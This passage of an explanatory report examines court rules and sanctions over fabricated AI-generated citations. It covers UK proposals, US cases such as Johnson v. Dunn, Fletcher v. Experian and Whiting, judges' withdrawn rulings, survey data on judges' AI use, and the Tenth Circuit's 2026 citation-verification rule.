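In January 2025, before the *Ayinde* ruling, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, agreed to study the use of AI in court documents. Its working group had to decide whether new rules were necessary, according to the council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. It published an interim report in February 2026 and a final report, with 15 recommendations, that October.

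The group decided against a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments or to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Lawyers would remain responsible for the accuracy of whatever they file. Canada's Federal Court, by contrast, chose to require declarations of AI use.

Witnesses would face stricter rules. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, because the evidence should be in their own words. Expert witnesses would have to explain any such use in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence (Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026)).

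A recent criminal case illustrates the worry, although the proposals cover only civil cases. Bot Mutiny reports that a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews and asked it for a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". But lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* fear that the vague word "influenced" could cover even routine preparation and research. The interim report, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), had exempted simple uses such as transcription and spell checking.

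The proposals will not bind anyone until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee turns them into a practice direction, a set of instructions that supplements the court rules. The working group also wants the direction to explain the existing penalties for misusing AI. It asked regulators to consider joint guidance and better training, which is close to what the High Court had demanded sixteen months earlier.

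### One procedure or many separate rules

Lawyers in England and Wales do not have to find out what each judge requires, as they do under American standing orders. A Hamid ruling also carries more weight than one trial judge's order, and the court can investigate supervisors who were not in the courtroom.

But the procedure still depends on individual judges to notice a problem and refer it. The County Court judge who learned of Forey's other fake cases considered reporting her to the Bar Standards Board, then accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers. The High Court learned about that incident because Forey disclosed it.

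The procedure also covers only lawyers. Lee provisionally classifies 64 percent of the entries on his list as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18 percent as involving lawyers or law-firm teams. The rest are mixed or unclear. Self-represented litigants were outside the Civil Justice Council group's remit, but it recommended urgent work on guidance for them after respondents to its consultation asked for it. Its chair, Sir Colin Birss, has separately suggested a strict page limit for litigants who set out their claims without a lawyer, because judges are struggling with long AI-drafted documents. A page limit would save reading time but would not prevent fake citations.

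The available counts cannot show which approach prevents more false citations. Charlotin's database has more than ten times as many American cases as Lee's list has British entries, but the United States has about five times as many people, and the two collections use different criteria. The growth of Lee's list also does not prove that *Ayinde* failed, because AI use may have grown faster than the number of errors, and judges may have become better at noticing them. The rulings and news reports do show that a firm warning from senior judges to the whole profession did not stop a major law firm or the public prosecutor from making the same mistake a year later.

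## Johnson v. Dunn and Fletcher v. Experian: heavier sanctions

By mid-2025, some American judges thought that fines of a few thousand dollars were not working. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama removed three lawyers from the case over five false citations instead of fining them. Seven months later, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief full of false quotations and said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been honest about it.

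### Five citations in two routine motions

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Butler Snow, a large law firm, represented Dunn. In May 2025 its lawyers asked for permission to question Johnson under oath, and filed a separate motion to make him hand over documents and answer written questions. Both sides agreed that the lawyers could question Johnson, and disagreed only about when.

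William Cranford drafted the motions and sent them to his supervisors. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. William Lunsford, the partner who led the group, did not read the first motion, and he skimmed and approved the second within about fifteen minutes. He later explained that his team relied on whoever added a citation to ensure its accuracy.

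One of the false citations was to *Kelley v. City of Birmingham*, supposedly a 2021 ruling that refused to delay the questioning of a witness. The only case of that name that Johnson's lawyers or the judge could find was about a traffic offense in 1939. Johnson's lawyers reported the false citations eight days after the first motion. Manasco searched for the cases herself and, the next day, ordered Dunn's lawyers to explain. Three hours later, Lunsford asked to be excused from the hearing, although he had not yet looked into the accusation. The following Monday, twelve days after the first motion, Dunn's lawyers admitted that the citations came from ChatGPT, compared with 85 days in *Mata*.

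Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about this problem in June 2023, the month of the *Mata* sanctions. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission from a group leader before using a chatbot for legal research, and then to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves knew about the policy and ignored it. Lunsford, who could have given permission, had never received a request. The lack of requests did not show that nobody was using AI, as with the handful of declarations in Canada's Federal Court.

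### Why the judge did not impose a fine

Manasco first had to find a power that allowed her to impose sanctions. Both motions concerned discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 does not apply to discovery motions. The exception's drafters expected the discovery rules to cover misconduct in such motions, but those rules do not address false statements of law. Alabama's professional rule on candor forbids only false statements that a lawyer makes knowingly. That left the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or its equivalent.

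Ordinary recklessness would not have been enough, but Manasco found that Reeves had gone further by ignoring repeated warnings from courts and from his own firm. Cranford and Lunsford did not know about ChatGPT, but neither had tried to check motions that carried their names. Manasco held that all three lawyers' conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". She also counted against Lunsford his attempt to skip the hearing.

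She then reviewed earlier AI cases, in which most fines were between $500 and $5,000. If fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also doubted that a fine means much to a lawyer whose client knows about the misconduct and still employs him. A representative of Alabama's attorney general had told her that Lunsford was still the attorney general's "counsel of choice".

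Manasco therefore publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and any other authorities that license them. They had ten days to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She did not lighten the sanctions even though genuine cases supported the same legal points. She reasoned that leniency would encourage lawyers to use unverified AI whenever they already felt sure of the law.

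Her argument about deterrence is weaker than it sounds. The number of cases can grow simply because more lawyers use AI, as with Lee's list of British cases. Cases also continued after her order, so by the same test removal does not deter lawyers either. Her other reason for removing the lawyers was that Johnson and the court should not have to keep dealing with people who had made false statements in the case, and that reason does not depend on deterrence.

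No appeals court appears to have reviewed the order. The Sixth Circuit cited it in March 2026 as an example of how severe a court's sanctions can be.

### Why the firm escaped

Butler Snow accepted responsibility for its lawyers and asked Manasco to limit any penalty to "a modest sanction" on the firm. She instead penalized the three lawyers and released the firm, finding that the firm itself had acted reasonably in warning its lawyers beforehand and investigating afterward.

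The investigation was unusually thorough. Butler Snow checked every citation in 40 federal cases handled by the lawyers named on the motions. It then paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to repeat the work. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other fabrications. These results also persuaded Manasco not to suspend the three lawyers from practicing in her district.

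The gap in Rule 11 also helped the firm. The rule requires a firm to share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless circumstances are exceptional. If Reeves had put the same citations in a motion to dismiss, Butler Snow would have had a harder time avoiding a penalty.

In *Lacey*, Wilner penalized the firms and spared the individual lawyers. Either approach can be defended, since individual lawyers decide whether to look up a citation, but a firm can set up a check that does not depend on one person's diligence. Butler Snow had no such check before May 2025. Its policy controlled who could use a chatbot, but Cranford did not normally check citations that his supervisors added. The firm has since promised to verify every authority before filing.

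Another Alabama case had a similar result. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025) reports that the judge publicly reprimanded the lawyer but did not sanction the firm, Gordon Rees.

### Fletcher v. Experian: the lawyer's changing account

The Fifth Circuit case began as an identity theft lawsuit by Robert Fletcher, who said somebody had opened a car loan account in his name. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had barely investigated the claims before suing, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay the other side about $33,000. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, wrote the reply brief in the appeal against that order. The appeal succeeded in January 2026, partly because Jaffer had not had enough opportunity to defend himself, but by then Hersh was in trouble over the brief.

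In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, most of them involving real cases. Hersh attributed four false quotations to one Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*. She cited another decision as reversing a sanction when it had upheld one. She also misquoted her opponent's brief and wrongly wrote that the other side had never served a formal Rule 11 motion.

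In December 2025, three months after Hersh filed the brief, the court ordered her to explain how she had verified it. She answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and sent more questions. She then named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex as her sources. When asked about AI, she admitted using it but said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

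The judges had no chat history from Hersh, so they worked by elimination. Google Scholar does not provide case summaries that could have misled her. The judges did not find the false quotations in the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw. Casetext and vLex are generative AI products, so if the quotations came from either of them, her first answer had been misleading. And a case database could not explain why she had misquoted her opponent's brief. The court concluded that AI had written much, if not all, of the brief and that Hersh had not checked the result. It thought she had probably used AI to write her explanation as well.

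This reasoning does not completely rule out that Hersh invented the quotations herself, but that would have been worse for her. The judges had also looked hard for an innocent source, and she had not pointed them to any of the summaries she blamed.

The Fifth Circuit ordered Hersh to pay the court $2,500, relying on its inherent power and on an appellate rule against "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar". The court had abandoned its proposed AI rule in 2024, and Elrod considered the existing rules "well equipped" for such cases. She wrote that the court would likely have imposed "lesser sanctions" if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

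The fine was half the one in *Mata*, even though another federal judge had already sanctioned Hersh in June 2025 for acting recklessly in a different case. That judge did not fine her but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. Because the fine for evasion was so low, she could not have saved much money by being honest.

### From a reminder to an indefinite suspension

Other courts have imposed much heavier sanctions, and some have imposed lighter ones. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush (2026) imposed the largest fines in the table below and cited *ByoPlanet* as a case that ended in dismissal. The sources for the other penalties are eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions* (2026), Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), Bott's *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (2026), and Sawicki's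 *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (2026).

| Case | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025) | Federal trial court in Florida | Dismissal |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026) | Sixth Circuit | $15,000 fine for each of two lawyers, plus all of their opponents' reasonable legal fees and double court costs |
| *Dec v. Mullin* (March 2026) | Seventh Circuit | Admonishment |
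| *Miller v. Regions Bank* (May 2026) | Federal trial court in Alabama | Removal from the case, six-month suspension from that court, public reprimand and referral to the state bar |
| *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (June 2026) | Seventh Circuit | $5,000 fine |
| Discipline of Arleesha Wilson (November 2026) | Supreme Court of Ohio | Indefinite suspension |

*Whiting* grew out of a dispute at a city fireworks show in Tennessee. In three related appeals, Van Irion and Russ Egli filed briefs containing more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. A footnote in the city's brief had questioned the citations. The judges ordered Irion and Egli to provide copies of the cases and explain who had written the briefs and how they had checked them. The two replied that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it.

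The two lawyers were appealing earlier sanctions, and both had a record of dishonesty toward courts, which also counted against them. Bush also wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* puts the legal fees at more than $30,000, which would bring the total to over $60,000. The court punished the lawyers without establishing whether they had used AI, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out.

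Wilson's Ohio suspension is the most severe penalty in the table, but fake citations were only part of the reason for it. She had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal judge ordered her to produce them, she filed 1,395 pages of case law that included none of them. She admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a contempt hearing, and he ordered her to pay $7,500. The disciplinary complaint also covered four other client matters. In one, her former clients won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute.

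The Seventh Circuit has been more lenient. In a bankruptcy dispute, it reminded a creditor's lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. Judge Hamilton dissented, complaining of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". In *Dec*, the court admonished a former chief immigration judge who had cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. It found her denial of using AI "plausible". The law firm Kegler Brown says the outcome was mild because the errors did not affect the merits and she accepted responsibility.

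The brief in *Perez-Castillo* was much worse. About half of the cases it cited did not exist or were not Seventh Circuit decisions as claimed, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). Almost none of its quotations could be traced, and the lawyer also misstated what witnesses and the immigration judge had said.

The Seventh Circuit's approach has affected penalties in the courts below it. In May 2026, an Indiana judge cited the appeals court's recent guidance in imposing a $2,000 sanction instead of the recommended $7,500 (Konnath, 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*). A lawyer in Indiana can thus expect a smaller penalty than one who does the same thing in Ohio, where *Whiting* applies, although individual judges still have a lot of discretion.

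### Size and the chance of being caught

A lawyer deciding whether to check a brief has to weigh the cost of checking against the size of the penalty and the chance of receiving it. Suppose checking takes two hours and the lawyer values an hour at $300, so checking costs $600. Suppose also that one in ten unchecked briefs contains a fabricated citation, and that courts catch and punish 20 percent of those. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

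An unchecked brief then has a 2 percent chance (10 percent of 20 percent) of leading to a penalty. A $2,500 fine therefore costs the lawyer an average of $50 per unchecked brief, far less than the $600 cost of checking. The table shows the same calculation for other penalties and detection rates, with a six-month suspension counted as $60,000 in lost income.

| Penalty | 20% caught | 40% caught | 80% caught |
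|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 fine | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| $15,000 fine | $300 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Suspension costing $60,000 | $1,200 | $2,400 | $4,800 |

Under these assumptions, the fine in *Fletcher* would be too small to make checking worthwhile even if courts caught every fabrication, since the average cost would be $250. The fine in *Whiting* would be large enough only if courts caught at least 40 percent of fabrications. This supports the view that small fines alone are inadequate. But doubling the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the fine, and it also exposes more false citations before they can influence a ruling.

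Courts have some ways to improve detection. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit wrote that the opposing lawyers' failure to notice the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" (EDRM, *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, 2026). The ABA Journal reports that courts are using increasingly strong language toward lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations. More directly, the Alabama Supreme Court barred a lawyer who had filed false citations from filing there again unless another lawyer also signed (Brauner, *Alabama Supreme Court drops the gavel on lawyer who apparently used AI*). A second signature helps only if the second lawyer reads the cases, which the local lawyers in Mississippi did not do.

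The example leaves out the embarrassment and lost business that can follow a sanction, which may hurt a lawyer more than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers think about the risk. Reeves had only five citations to look up. If that took 15 minutes, it would have cost $75 at the same hourly rate, and a 2 percent chance of a $15,000 fine would have been reason enough to do it. He still did not check, despite having access to Westlaw, a written policy and two years of news stories about *Mata*. A larger penalty has no effect on a lawyer who does not suspect that the citations might be false. For such lawyers, a firm's routine check before filing is likely to help more.

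The timing of the misconduct also matters, because a penalty cannot deter mistakes already made. In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi declined to add to a sanction that another court had imposed the year before, because the new case involved errors from around the same time (Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations*).

### Concealment and unequal burdens

Harsh penalties may give lawyers a reason to hide what they did. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama ordered Gregory Harp, a solo practitioner, to preserve and hand over his ChatGPT records, but he deleted his account. Judge Mooty inferred that the missing records would have shown ChatGPT producing the fabricated quotations. He wrote that lawyers who admit such mistakes will probably keep their standing with the court, while those who cover them up "may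 well lose their career", according to Law360's *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use*.

This threat works only if admitting the truth is clearly cheaper than lying. Suppose a lawyer who owns up would pay $1,000 and one caught lying would pay $2,500. Lying then costs less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40 percent. Multiplying both penalties by ten would not change this. A court that wants honest answers needs to make the penalty for lying many times larger than the penalty for owning up, which it can do by being lenient toward lawyers who own up.

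Courts so far have not consistently treated lawyers more leniently for being candid. The *Johnson* lawyers admitted the truth on the next working day after Manasco's order, but were still removed from the case and faced professional discipline. Howe admitted everything in *Farris* and lost both the case and his fee, while Hersh evaded the court's questions and paid $2,500. The difference in treatment is clearer within the Northern District of Alabama, where Manasco decided against suspending the *Johnson* lawyers and Mooty suspended Harp for six months. Manasco gave weight to the *Johnson* lawyers' remorse and the clean results of the Morgan Lewis review.

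That review also shows that a large firm can give its lawyers protection that a solo practitioner lacks. Harp had no firm to pay 28 outside lawyers to go through his old filings. Fixed fines also affect lawyers unequally, since $15,000 is a minor expense for some and ruinous for others. In Ohio, Wilson agreed to pay off her $7,500 penalty at $250 a month but had made no payments by the time of her disciplinary hearing. *Whiting* allowed for differences in means by letting Irion and Egli submit a confidential statement of their finances if they could not afford to pay.

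Sanctions on lawyers can also harm their clients. Manasco thought removing Dunn's lawyers would cause him little hardship, because the attorney general's office had others ready to take over. Few clients have a state government's lawyers available to replace their own. Dismissal is harsher, because it can end a client's case over citations the client never saw. Bush chose not to penalize Whiting himself, because there was no evidence that he had taken part in the misconduct.

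## False citations in judges' own orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other errors introduced by their staff. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search engine. A few weeks earlier, a Georgia appeals court had reviewed a case in which the trial judge relied on two nonexistent cases, apparently by signing an order that one side's lawyer had written.

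A false citation does more damage in a ruling than in a brief. The other side can answer a brief before the judge decides, but a ruling takes effect at once, and lawyers in other cases can cite it.

### A securities ruling in New Jersey

Shareholders sued CorMedix, a drug company, claiming it had lied about one of its products. On June 30, 2025, Neals refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Three weeks later Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, sent him a letter listing mistakes in the ruling. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* goes through them one by one.

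Neals had cited three decisions in support of the shareholders, although the judges in all three had ruled for the companies. He also seemed to have the wrong court and year for one of them. He had attributed five quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Two more quotations supposedly came from the defendants, one of them a claim by the chief executive that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Misquoting defendants is especially serious in a lawsuit about whether a company's statements were true.

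Lichtman said he was not asking Neals to reconsider the decision, but Neals withdrew it the next day. By then it had been public for 23 days, and lawyers in another securities case had cited it to support their own clients. They agreed to withdraw the citation after their opponents pointed out some of the errors.

### A restraining order in Mississippi

Wingate's case concerned a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. On July 20, 2025, he blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order.

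Judge Henry Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case and two defendants nobody had sued, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The order attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory", and relied on sworn declarations from four people who were not in the court's records. Anyone who compared the order with the case file could have found these errors without a legal database.

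Lawyers on both sides noticed them, the Magnolia Tribune reported. The state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate for a correction on July 22. The next day he replaced the original on the docket, the court's public list of filings, with a corrected version that kept the date of July 20. The state then asked him to address the errors and restore the original. He refused on August 1, writing "No further explanation is warranted", as ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports. He called the mistakes clerical.

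The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals court decision. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on July 28 that they had searched for the case and that it seemed either not to exist or to have the wrong citation.

### What the judges told Senator Grassley

On October 6, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and urged them to restore the original orders to the docket, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

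Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) answered about two weeks later in letters to the federal courts' administrative office, which passed them on.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | Law school intern | Law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for help with an early draft |
| Rule at the time | Spoken ban on generative AI for research and drafting | None mentioned in the letter |
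| Checks skipped | Several levels of review, including citation-checking software | Several levels of review, including citation-checking software |
| Changes since | Written ban and a stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

Both judges said an early draft had reached the docket by mistake, but neither explained how an unreviewed draft became a court order. Their letters describe the mistake in nearly the same words, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," so they are not fully independent accounts.

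Wingate's explanation is less complete than Neals's. He wrote that the clerk had used Perplexity to summarize public information on the docket, but the plaintiffs he wrongly named were not on it. The skipped review could explain the errors in the first order but not those in the second. Either his staff reviewed the corrected version and missed *Cousins*, or they skipped the review again. He did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although the reporters had questioned it almost three months earlier.

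Grassley praised both judges for acknowledging their mistakes and called on the courts to adopt stronger and permanent AI policies (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*).

### The Fifth Circuit takes the case away

Wingate later blocked the Mississippi law with a preliminary injunction, which can last as long as the lawsuit, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit. At the hearing, one appeals judge asked whether they could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

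On October 22, 2026, the court canceled the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith, joined by one colleague, wrote that the proceedings had been "a botch job, to say the least". The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the outcome but joined only the final paragraph of his opinion (Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

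The fabrications were one reason for this, but Smith also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and he spent ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret the Mississippi law. So the ruling does not show that a false citation alone would get a judge removed from a case.

The Fifth Circuit did not sanction Wingate. The plaintiffs lost the injunction that protected them, at least for now, although their lawyers had not opposed the state's request to correct the first order. Lacey similarly lost a motion in Los Angeles because of her lawyers' false citations. The appeals court ruled 15 months after the restraining order, and *Cousins* was in the corrected order throughout.

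### Shahid v. Esaam: signing a lawyer's draft

Wilner, the retired judge in *Lacey*, looked up the false citations before he ruled. The trial judge in *Shahid v. Esaam* apparently did not.

A Georgia trial judge refused to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Her husband, Sufyan Esaam, had published notice of the divorce case instead of having the papers delivered to her, and she said he had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited the two nonexistent cases in an earlier filing and appeared to have drafted the order.

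In many state courts, judges commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains. This saves judges time, but it can make one side's false citation part of the court's own reasoning.

Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she appealed. Lynch did not respond to the point, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own brief were fake or irrelevant, including a fake one she used to ask for legal fees. On June 30, 2025, the day Neals issued his *CorMedix* ruling, the appeals court canceled the trial judge's order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could (Watkins, 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*).

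Esaam's one good procedural argument was that the trial court hearing had no transcript, and without one, Georgia appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two fake cases overcame this presumption. That should help other people who find a fake case in an order against them. But Shahid needed the court's permission to appeal, and without it the order might have stood.

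Watkins could not determine who had put the fake cases into the order, because his court does not hear new evidence. He suspected that AI had been used in Lynch's filings but made no finding on that either.

Two similar cases followed in 2026. In March, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing fake cases in a dispute over custody of a dog. A San Diego court commissioner, who has since become a judge, had approved an order containing fake citations, and the appeals court warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders (Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026)). In May, the Georgia Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and ordered her to take more legal training. False citations she was responsible for had ended up in a ruling that denied a murder defendant a new trial,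 according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026).

When a lawyer supplies the draft, the other side has some chance to catch the error early. Lynch's fake cases were in a filing that both Shahid and the trial judge could have checked. Nobody outside Neals's and Wingate's offices could check their rulings before they took effect.

### Who can question a judge

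Judges have a duty to get their citations right. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor, told the ABA Journal that ethics rules require judges to work competently and diligently, and that they can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers. But Rule 11 covers only papers that lawyers and parties present to a court, so a judge who signs an order does not certify anything under it, and a litigant cannot use it to seek sanctions against the judge.

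Catching the error is mostly up to the parties, who have less incentive to do so than to check an opponent's brief. The winner has little reason to complain about a favorable ruling. The loser has more reason but may not want to offend a judge who will decide the rest of the case. That might be why Lichtman did not ask Neals to change his decision.

Finding out what happened is even harder. Judge Castel questioned the *Mata* lawyers in open court, and the Fifth Circuit sent Heather Hersh several rounds of questions in *Fletcher*. The law professor Christina Frohock told Vance and Bose that a judge can demand explanations from a lawyer but "it's not true in the other direction". She thought the public would probably never learn how Wingate's errors arose unless an appeals court demanded an answer. Senator Grassley eventually got the answer through his inquiry, but few litigants can count on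 a senator taking an interest in their case. The Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's letter for its own account.

Both judges also harmed the public record by removing their flawed rulings from view. They said they did not want anyone to rely on the rulings, a reasonable worry since lawyers had already cited the *CorMedix* ruling elsewhere, but they could have left the rulings on the docket and marked them as withdrawn. Neals acknowledged in a footnote to his final opinion that he had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote, as he quoted it to Grassley, does not mention AI or any errors. In Mississippi, the original order remained available only because the state had attached a copy to a motion. The Fifth Circuit judges wrote that they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that it had.

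Appeals courts can cancel a judge's order and, in rare cases, reassign the case, but these steps protect the parties rather than discipline the judge. The rulings and news coverage of the cases described here mention no discipline for any of the judges or the San Diego commissioner. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but other judges handle complaints largely in confidence, so some may have been filed without being reported. In the three cases that involved lawyers' false citations, the appeals courts penalized the lawyers.

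### How many judges use AI

The best figures come from a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in the courts they studied, and 112 replied.

More than 60 percent of the judges who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily (Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026)). Legal research was the most common use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). A third of the judges allowed or encouraged AI use in their chambers, 20 percent formally prohibited it, and nearly 18 percent discouraged it (Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*).

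The low response rate makes these figures uncertain. The share of AI users in the whole sample could be anywhere from about 14 percent, if none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used AI, to about 91 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

The survey also doesn't reliably measure how clerks and interns use AI, because judges can only report the use they know about. Neals wrote that his intern had used ChatGPT without telling anyone.

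### New rules for chambers

Federal judges received interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. A task force set up earlier that year had prepared it. In its letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions". Under the guidance, judges and staff should not delegate core judicial work, such as deciding cases, to AI, and should independently verify everything it produces. They remain accountable for work done with AI's help.

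The guidance recommends that judges consider whether to disclose their use of AI but does not tell them to, although some of the same courts require lawyers to disclose theirs. Compulsory disclosure by judges would have the same weakness as Canada's rule, because a declaration does not show whether the citations are real. A judge would also have to know when staff had used AI.

Some other court systems have gone further. California requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies on its use. New York's interim policy covers every judge and court employee, requires training and lets a central office decide which tools they may use, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026). The office's approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is good at legal research. The New York courts' advisory committee says judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

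In July 2025, India's Kerala High Court barred its district courts from using generative AI for decisions and legal reasoning, but allowed it for translation and administrative work if someone verifies the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the first such policy by an Indian court. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems meant to help judges research or apply the law as high-risk.

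Neals's ban has drawn criticism from other judges and law professors, who think courts would gain more by embracing the technology (Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025)). A written ban also may not stop another intern from using AI, since the last one broke both Neals's spoken ban and the law school's policy. The ban's scope is also unclear, because Neals exempts ordinary research tools with built-in AI, which his staff cannot avoid, and the software that checks his citations uses AI too.

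Wingate's new procedure is more promising because it does not depend on knowing who used AI. Most of the other policies cover AI use by judges and their staff, so they would not have helped in *Shahid*, where the false citations seem to have come from a lawyer. If Wingate's staff also apply the procedure to drafts that lawyers submit, a clerk who tries to print a fake case from Westlaw will find that it isn't there. Errors like those in *CorMedix* are harder to catch because the cases were mostly real, so the clerk would have to read the printouts.

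## The 2026 rules that require citations to be verified

Wingate's staff must now print every case cited in a draft, whether or not anyone used AI to write it. In 2026 several courts adopted rules that require similar care from filers. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, approved the most detailed of these rules on November 20. From January 1, 2027, its filers must certify that a human has checked the authorities they cite.

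### The Tenth Circuit's rule

The Tenth Circuit hears appeals from federal courts in Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming. It is the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule of this kind, and the rule covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026).

The Russian legal news agency RAPSI gives a fuller account, drawing on the court's papers and Reuters. Filers must confirm that every authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The document must also comply with procedural and ethical rules, the record must support its factual claims, and nobody may file it for an improper purpose such as delay or running up costs.

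The provisions on facts and improper purposes closely follow Rule 11, which was written for trial courts. Appeals courts have often used other powers against false citations, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Fletcher*. The Tenth Circuit now has something like its own Rule 11, which explicitly requires a citation check.

The court can act on its own or at an opponent's request. It can treat the affected argument as waived, so the party can no longer make it, or strike the whole document. It can dismiss the appeal or uphold the ruling under appeal. It can also impose a fine, make the filer pay the opponent's resulting costs, including lawyers' fees, and start disciplinary proceedings, which can end in a reprimand, a suspension or the loss of the right to practice before the court.

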